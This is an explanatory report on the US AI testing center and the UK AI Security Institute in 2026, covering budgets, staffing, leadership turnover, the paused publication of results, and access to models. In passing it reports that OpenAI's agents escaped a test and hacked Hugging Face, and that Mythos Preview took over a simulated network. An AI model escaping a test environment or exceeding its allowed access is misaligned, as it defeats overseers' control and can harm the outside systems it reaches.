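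Under a stopgap, the center has to wait for its increase unless Congress writes in an exception. The White House has asked for exceptions, but the examples Trapnell gives are defense, missile defense and fighting wildfires. If the stopgap runs to the end of March, the center will have gone half the fiscal year without the increase, which is worth about $8.5 million over six months. Congress could still provide the full amount in the spring, but the center would have only six months to spend it and cannot recruit dozens of specialists that quickly. Lawmakers have also proposed authorizing larger budgets, but an authorization provides no money.

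### What $10 million buys

The center's budget is small. By a rough calculation, $10 million would pay for 43 technical employees if the center bought nothing else, or 30 if it set aside 30% for computing, contracts and travel. This assumes that each employee costs about $230,000 a year, made up of a $170,000 salary, toward the upper end of the ordinary federal pay scale, and another 35% for pension, health insurance and payroll taxes.

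NIST's budget offers a check on that figure. Dividing its laboratory funding of $843.9 million by its roughly 2,800 employees gives about $300,000 each. This average is crude because the funding covers equipment and grants as well as pay, and other accounts pay for some of the staff.

| Assumption | People for $10 million | People for $28 million |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits only, $230,000 each | 43 | 122 |
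| The same, after setting aside 30% for other costs | 30 | 85 |
| NIST's average spending per employee, $300,000 | 33 | 93 |

The current $10 million budget supports an estimated 30 technical staff, and the 2027 request would support about 90. Even 90 is fewer than the 100-plus technical staff the UK institute already reports. The estimate of 30 may be too high, because part of the money pays for managers and for staff who work on standards and industry outreach, and testing stronger models takes more computing. If costs rise by 3% a year, a budget that stays at $10 million for three years buys about 6% less in the third year than in the first, equivalent to losing two people from a team of 30.

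### How an office can keep its budget and lose capacity

Departures reduce an office's capacity most directly when nobody can fill the empty posts. If an office of 30 people shrank at NIST's 2025 rate of 17% a year, it would have about 25 people after one year and 21 after two, while its budget line stayed the same. The office could spend the unused salaries on contractors or computing, but that would not easily replace an evaluator who could interpret a strange result, or whom a developer trusted with an unreleased model.

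*Agency Workforce Changes*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that Trump's hiring restrictions allowed exemptions for jobs related to national security and for others that the head of the federal personnel office approved. The center had a good case for an exemption because it tests for national security risks. Even with one, it would have had to persuade candidates to join an agency that had just prepared to fire its newest employees.

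Spending delays can also reduce the staff time available to an office. Congress finished the 2026 appropriation in January, but at the end of March, halfway through the fiscal year, NIST was still waiting for the executive branch to approve its spending plan, according to the committee's minutes. A manager who does not know how much money will arrive is likely to put off hiring, and a specialist with another offer may take it.

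Meanwhile the center's workload grew. Trump's AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 of its recommended actions. By March 2026 the center was leading a task force of several agencies, testing Chinese models at short notice, and helping run discussions on what stops hospitals, schools and banks from adopting AI. These jobs may be useful, but with a flat budget they take time from testing American models before release.

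The center also depends on the rest of NIST for payroll, purchasing and legal review, which an office of 30 people cannot run on its own. Zhang found that some of the greatest staff losses across the science agencies were in administration and program management. NIST planned to absorb its budget cut by letting people leave, slowing hiring outside its priority areas and reducing grants and contracts. Grant cuts could affect the center indirectly, because universities such as Carnegie Mellon share private test sets and data with it.

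NIST's encryption testing shows how losing ordinary staff can slow the agency's work. Federal agencies trust companies' encryption products only after NIST validates them, and junior employees used to do much of the review. The 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days. The program had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. CyberScoop reported that its manager, David Hawes, told the same information security board that the program had done so "in spite of the loss" of staff and would otherwise be much further ahead. A decline in the center's work would be harder to see than this backlog, which companies notice because they are waiting for their certificates. Few people outside the government would notice an AI evaluation that the center never ran.

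The center may be cut less than the laboratories around it, because NIST has chosen to protect AI, among other subjects. Stine said the laboratory would "adequately resource" emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, and the 2027 budget request would expand the center while shrinking the surrounding laboratories. That would protect the center's own tests but could weaken the measurement research it draws on.

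## The US center in 2026: lost directors, halted publication and a new name

The US center's budget held steady in 2026, and the White House asked Congress to raise it. In the same year the center went through two directors, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results, and it took its third name. Donald Trump was president throughout, and Howard Lutnick, who had set the center's mandate in 2025, was still commerce secretary, so a search for reversals only after elections would miss these changes.

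### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, but he was out within four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's explanation that it had chosen someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, instead says the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic.

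The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with only about 40 organizations, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites. The government apparently would not let a former Anthropic researcher run the testing office, even though it was willing to rely on the company's model. This matters for future appointments too, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them.

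The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Within weeks the center announced its new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. A spokesperson confirmed that the center's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing", so Anthropic's agreement had survived both the Pentagon's quarrel with the company and Burns's removal.

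Later in May the Commerce Department deleted the web page about the three new agreements and never explained why. The deletion did not by itself cancel the agreements. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which the agency updated on 30 September, still describes leading companies as voluntary partners in testing models before release.

### What the June order assigned, and to whom

Senior officials who had not usually dealt with AI became involved because of Mythos Preview, the model that had taken over a simulated corporate network in the UK institute's tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent's early involvement helps explain why the Treasury took a leading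 role in testing AI models.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists the release of Mythos as one of the motives for the order. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump rejected that draft as a threat to innovation, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days.

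The order divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who is responsible | Commerce Department's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consultation, through NIST's director |
| Determine which models are "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the Pentagon | None named |
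| Design the voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Consultation, through NIST's director |
| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws | Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | None named |

The order does not mention the US center. Its parent agency has a say in the design of the tests and the framework, but the NSA's director need not consult the agency when judging a particular model. The order covers only cyber abilities, however, and does not explicitly take any work away from the center. The center could continue testing for biological, chemical and hacking risks under its own agreements with developers.

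The three agencies were probably not all ready for the job. CISA, which protects civilian networks and critical infrastructure, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Brennan Center also argues that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide effort. The NSA had escaped the steepest cuts and has far more experience of hacking than a center of about 30 people could have, so moving the cyber tests there might well have improved them. But the government would still have needed people who could run a fair test on an unfamiliar language model, and the center already had them. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work the center was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal report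 summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The instruction to stop publishing

That report appeared on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Unnamed sources told the Journal that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The center would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

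In the order, Trump told the three agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". He gave no instructions about the center's own reports, so the order did not require the pause in publication. Because the pause came from officials rather than a published document, outsiders could not tell which reports it covered or when it would end.

The same concern about Mythos increased the demand for testing and led to the center losing its public role. Test results for a weak model interest mainly researchers and customers, but results for a model that can break into a network help both defenders and thieves deciding which model to steal. Officials who see a model that way want more testing but want fewer people to see the results, so they turn to agencies that routinely handle secrets. Lutnick had assigned the center to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so it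 looked less suitable as the models became more dangerous.

This is a good reason to keep some details secret, such as an unpatched flaw or the exact method of an attack, but a poor reason to hide overall scores. The UK institute had published its success rates for Mythos Preview in April, with advice on defense, and no one could have learned from those figures how to carry out the attack.

The public soon had a practical reason to want the center's findings. On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic took both models offline. According to Axios, Amazon had raised safety concerns about the models with Bessent. The Brennan Center describes a tip from another company about a loophole in the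 models' safeguards.

The center seems to have tested the model only days before the model went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between people with influence over the president. The center also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Without published results, nobody outside government could judge whether the evidence supported either decision.

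Developers' reports suggest that the US center had less visible effect than the UK institute. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The UK institute has more than three times the staff, which could explain much of the difference. The center may also have reported flaws that the companies did not mention. But these reports were among the few remaining places where the public could have seen evidence of the center's work.

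### A Republican objection

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help researchers and companies build better tests, and he called NIST's team a trusted resource for American AI developers.

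Budd's main example was China. He wrote that the center had published security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products. The accompanying press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Budd also endorsed the NSA's new role and suggested that the two offices work together.

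Budd's letter is real but limited support from the president's own party, sent within three weeks of the news. He signed it alone, and the phrase "to the extent possible" left the White House free to decide how much was possible. His argument for publishing is strongest for Chinese models and would not necessarily lead him to defend a report that embarrassed an American company. He evidently thought the decision lay with the White House, since he addressed the letter there and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose Commerce Department houses the center.

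### What still appeared after June

Despite the pause, on 17 July the center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had finished the work on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai put the model's weights online. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

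Like the 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the center's summary reported both good and bad findings about a Chinese model. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. However, GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The evaluators added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

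Other work also reached the public.

| When | What appeared | Who published it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 assessment | The US center | Abilities and safeguards of a Chinese model |
| July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | The US center and the UK institute | Hacking abilities of a Chinese model |
| 28 October | DualChem | Scale AI, a testing company | A chemistry test, with results for about 30 models |
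| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift" | NIST | How to test how much AI helps a user |

The evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited this result in a 13 August letter to Lutnick.

DualChem took longer. Scale AI and the center had announced their partnership in February 2025, and it lasted through two changes to the center's name. The government chose the test's subject, and Scale, a private company, released the results. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The models Scale tested answered about half of them correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI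 benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

After the reported pause, the center helped publish two assessments of particular models, both Chinese. This may be because Trump's AI Action Plan calls for such evaluations, and because the center can test open-weight models without promising their developers confidentiality. The evaluations are also useful because American businesses increasingly use Chinese models. Data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many models, show that Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of weekly US use since February 2026, up from an average of 11% the year before, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

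The pause therefore limited public knowledge of American models most, because the center has privileged access to them. An outside laboratory could repeat the GLM-5.2 tests, but not a test of an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards removed.

Even the reports on China became narrower. Khanna (2026) complained that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan specifically calls for them. The published key findings on GLM-5.2 contain nothing on the subject. This is a small loss for someone who cares mainly about dangerous capabilities, and it frees staff for other tests. It also shows how quickly agencies can stop following a president's written instruction, even while that president is in office.

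### No permanent director

Fall resigned on 20 July, three days after the GLM-5.2 release. The Commerce Department gave no reason. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department had introduced Fall as the center's "next Director" and, in the statement Mitchell quotes, had not indicated any time limit. In his letter, Khanna refers to reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, but he also writes that Fall resigned. Several accounts suggest that the White House forced Burns out, but there is little evidence that it did the same to Fall.

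Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became the center's acting director. He had taken over NIST three weeks earlier, on 30 June. The department expected to announce a permanent successor "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press reported on the center's condition, Raman was still doing both jobs.

Even without a full-time director, the center was testing frontier models much as it had since the Biden administration, two sources told Transformer in July. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. But the center had no full-time chief to argue for its findings when Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross were deciding what to do about a model. Its acting director, who also had an entire agency to run, was poorly placed to recruit.

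By the end of September the center was not recruiting. Its careers page lists six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. NIST notes that each "is not hiring at this time" but gives no reason. Uncertainty about the 2027 budget may have played a part, since Congress had not yet approved the increase the White House wanted. The Associated Press also mentions departures from the center but gives no number, so it is unclear how much testing skill the center lost.

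### The third name

The center's latest change of name was part of a wider change in federal terminology. On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump wanted the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Researchers normally use *superintelligence* only for systems far more capable than people, but federal agencies now use it for ordinary AI as well.

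By the next day, NIST had updated the center's careers page and its own general page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now called *Super intelligence*. The center became CAISSI, but its website still lists essentially the tasks that Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 renaming removed the word "safety" and came with a new mandate, whereas in 2026 Trump replaced a term across the whole government without changing the mandate, so the new name is very weak evidence of his plans for testing.

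### Toward the White House

The more important change that autumn was in who gave the center its instructions. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar. Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

Eight days later the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. A Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials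 to move to White House* (2026). If that is right, the White House had helped run the center since about April, which would explain why Cairncross could stop its reports in June and why Budd wrote to the two men rather than to Lutnick.

On 8 November the Associated Press quoted two former officials as saying that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials requested anonymity to protect people still at the center. The center's formal reporting line had not changed. Its careers page describes it as a research unit "reporting directly to the NIST Director", and an informal arrangement would not require anyone to correct the page.

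Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. This worry has a specific basis, since one of the two men named as the officials' new superiors had reportedly stopped the center's publications. Cairncross was also in a dispute with Bessent. According to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross had reacted too slowly. If evaluators report to one side of such a dispute, the other side may discount their results.

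Other people see an opportunity, because a center closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of June support the claim about prominence. The center had the technical staff and had apparently tested the disputed model, but people with better access to Trump made the decision. An official who can bring test results to the meeting where a decision is made may do more for safety than a publication that the president's advisers never read.

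More money is a weaker argument for the reported move. The White House had already requested a larger budget for the center months earlier, so the center did not need to give up its distance from the White House to get that support. According to Transformer, the center had also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

A move to the White House would also make the center's leadership more vulnerable to the next change of administration. Most White House staff leave with the president, while career employees at NIST normally stay. The three officials can return to NIST in January 2029 if they remain its employees on loan, but if they become presidential staff, their knowledge of the tests and their relationships with developers could leave government with them.

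A permanent director with testing experience, a larger appropriation or a published assessment of an American model would each support the more hopeful view. The center had none of these when the Associated Press wrote about it. In late November, the news item on NIST's page for the center was still the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

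## The UK institute under three prime ministers

The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers: Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Like the US center, it has changed its name and lost part of its mandate. But in late 2026 it was still testing new models and publishing warnings about them, months after White House officials had reportedly told the US center to stop issuing reports.

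### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to help Britain build and safely adopt the large models behind chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and testing models for dangerous abilities soon became its main work. That November Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. He gave it a remit ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

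Labour won the July 2024 general election, and Starmer replaced Sunak. The new ministers could have closed the institute without asking Parliament, but they kept it.

The change to a Labour government was a fairly easy test for the institute. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, so its ministers wanted at least as much oversight of AI as their predecessors. Burnham, who replaced Starmer in 2026, is also from Labour and has called for even more oversight. No prime minister who disliked the institute's purpose has yet taken office, so its record is little evidence of how it would fare under one.

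Labour has not passed the law it promised. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The institute was still operating after its founder's government had left office, but it had gained no legal protection.

### A new name from the government that kept it

Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, seven months after the election. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration on AI. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the new name as part of a strategy of aligning with Donald Trump. The American renaming came almost four months later, so Kyle could not have been copying it, but he may have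 been responding to the same political shift in Washington.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that the institute "will not focus on" these issues. The letter added a limit on future work to the statement's description of what the team already did.

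Hogarth backed him, insisting that the focus had been on security "from the start". That is true of most of the institute's work, but not all. Sunak had included bias in the institute's remit, and Meyer notes that it had looked at whether AI could reinforce social biases when transport or emergency services used it. The institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects.

The changes look different from one subject to the next.

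| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Central | Central |
| Crime, such as fraud and child sexual abuse | Part of the remit | A new team, working with the Home Office |
| AI systems acting outside human control | On the list of subjects | Still on the list |
| Persuasion and other effects on society | On the list, with outside grants | Partly continued |
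| Bias and discrimination | In Sunak's remit, with outside grants | Dropped; the department funds work on it elsewhere |
| Models from any country, open or closed | No special instruction | A "leading role" in testing them |

Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok", but later evidence contradicts this. Kyle's letter to Onwurah warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's May 2025 research agenda included autonomous systems, and it went on to fund outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Britain therefore kept working on a subject that the US commerce secretary left off his list of examples in June 2025.

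The institute also continued some work on society, and its 2025 agenda included "human influence" and "societal resilience". In July 2025 researchers from the institute and several universities released *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which measured how far chatbots could shift the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. The government would probably not have allowed that experiment if it had wanted the institute to avoid politically sensitive subjects.

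Kyle's claim was therefore mostly right about dangerous capabilities and wrong about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said that ignoring such harms could turn the public against AI. He thought it unclear whether anyone else in government would address these harms.

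Kyle answered that his department handled bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and fit for use). But those programs don't replace what the institute could have done, because its staff, unlike a challenge fund, can examine a model before release with the safeguards off. The renaming therefore ended the government's best chance of finding bias in a frontier model early.

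Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would study the dangers of using commercial models in defense, where attackers might exploit a model's weaknesses or extract sensitive data from it. But she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators "insulated from industry partnerships".

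Khlaaf had reason to worry about industry ties. When the government renamed the institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. The government would now be testing Anthropic's models for danger while hoping to use them to improve its own services. The institute's later results don't suggest that it went easy on the company. For example, it published figures showing how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack a network. But these figures are only weak evidence of independence, because Anthropic itself had treated the model as too dangerous for general release.

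### What a four-year budget is worth

In October 2025 the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published its research budgets up to March 2030. It gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The plan runs a year longer than the department's day-to-day budget because the Treasury treats research as investment.

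Ministers had protected the institute from sudden cuts, and the department described the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations", but the money would buy less each year. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than the institute received in 2025/26. Over the same period, the department's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation.

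The plan still makes hiring easier than the US center's yearly budget does, but DSIT calls its figures "a guide" and keeps the right to move money between years, reallocate a program's unspent money, and cut work that doesn't deliver the expected results. An office that has trouble recruiting could therefore lose the money for its unfilled posts. The next general election must take place by August 2029, so a government that had no part in the plan may control most of the plan's final year.

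So far ministers have used this flexibility in the institute's favor. On 24 October 2026, a year after DSIT published its plan, Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would more than reverse the squeeze. If the institute spent it evenly over the last three years of DSIT's plan, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

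The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million would pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic would give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits go to the lab rather than the institute, but they give the British government another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models the institute tests.

### New directors and a new department

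Ministers and officials give only rough figures for the size of the institute's technical staff. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

The institute seems to have recruited well. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than private companies, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

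The institute has changed directors without the turmoil the US center went through in 2026. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, ran it in its early years. By the autumn of 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI, and was now helping to run the institute under a Labour one. That spring, Collin Burns had reportedly lost the top job at the US center partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

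Burnham made a larger change to the institute's parent department. In July 2026 he merged DSIT with the business department and moved responsibility for digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The merged department is called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The new department took over DSIT's science role, so it is probably the institute's formal home, but official pages are inconsistent. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT, which no longer existed under that name. Narayan holds posts in both the new department and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government and led the announcement of that autumn's AI security measures. The institute could end up answering to ministers in both departments.

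A merger like this is a risk for an office without a statute, even when nobody intends harm. Officials have to divide staff, budgets and buildings, and a small unit can lose out. But the institute also gained from the reshuffle, because Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. It now has a minister who can argue for it when the cabinet discusses AI. The US center had no such advocate when Trump's advisers were deciding what to do about Anthropic's models.

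### The October security measures

On 12 October 2026 the government said it would extend two pilot projects that had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It said it would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control.

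The institute's main new task was to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the country should respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Narayan also said that the institute would play a significant part in developing technical standards, and that its staff were evaluating the latest models.

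In his speech that day, Narayan recalled the factory inspectorate Britain created in 1833 with only four inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The institute has the opposite problem. It has plenty of expertise but little legal power, whereas the 1833 inspectors could enter a factory without the owner's permission. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he only asked AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

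### No power to demand a model

A few weeks earlier, British testers had learned how much their access to new models depended on permission. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, had reportedly also helped to stop the US center's public reports.

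A senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model and aimed to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

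Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report, on 11 October, that Washington had dropped it. The real gap was longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared. Even 17 days is a serious delay for pre-deployment testing. The institute's automated tests can take up to two weeks, including checking and reporting, so a model could reach customers before the evaluators could report any findings to its developer.

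Without new legislation, the institute could not compel a company to hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of this power among ten "critical gaps" in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. It adds that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

Parliament could solve part of the problem by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to give the institute access first. A company that wanted British customers would probably comply, but a British law could not release an American company from its duties under American law. The September request was voluntary, but three months earlier the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Under an order like that, Anthropic would have to choose between breaking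 American law and staying out of the British market.

Some of the institute's work does not need early access. It can test models with downloadable weights, as it did with Kimi K3, and American and other evaluators already use Inspect, its free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to do more work of this kind, such as setting requirements for private companies that check AI systems and developing ways to verify developers' claims. These projects would make it less dependent on American goodwill, but the government would still need early access to learn what the next model could do before its release.

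### Parliament asks for a regulator

Three parliamentary committees pressed the government on AI safety that autumn. On 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). The business committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November.

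The business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its members call the institute's work "invaluable" but warn that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The gaps they want to close include the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

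The committee wants a separate statutory regulator to oversee AI companies. Keeping it apart from the institute makes sense because developers probably share more with evaluators who cannot punish them. A company might hesitate to hand over a model without safeguards if the same office could then block its release. But the separation could not be complete, because a new regulator would need people who can run these tests and would have to hire them away from the institute or rely on the institute's results. Relying on those results would give companies the same reason to be careful about what they shared.

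A regulator with its own statute would not by itself make the institute more secure, because ministers could still merge or shrink it by internal decision unless Parliament also wrote the institute into law. An act requiring the regulator to use the institute's tests would help, because closing the institute would then leave the regulator unable to do its job.

In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers normally answer a committee's report within two months, so a reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

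### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about the speed of AI progress (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs who question the prime minister, and his office published all four pages.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They concluded that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", in the transcript that Byrne (2026) posted as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They also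 told Burnham that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Few government offices tell a prime minister in public that nobody has reliable methods for controlling an important technology. But the letter was a weak test of the institute's independence, because its warning helped Burnham make his case for a promise he had made in September, to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Publishing a finding that embarrassed his ministers would be a stronger test.

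Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and plans for an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. One of his four principles was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and he suggested that some might work inside the companies. But in the measures that the Prime Minister's Office set out that day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, without proposing a power to make them accept it.

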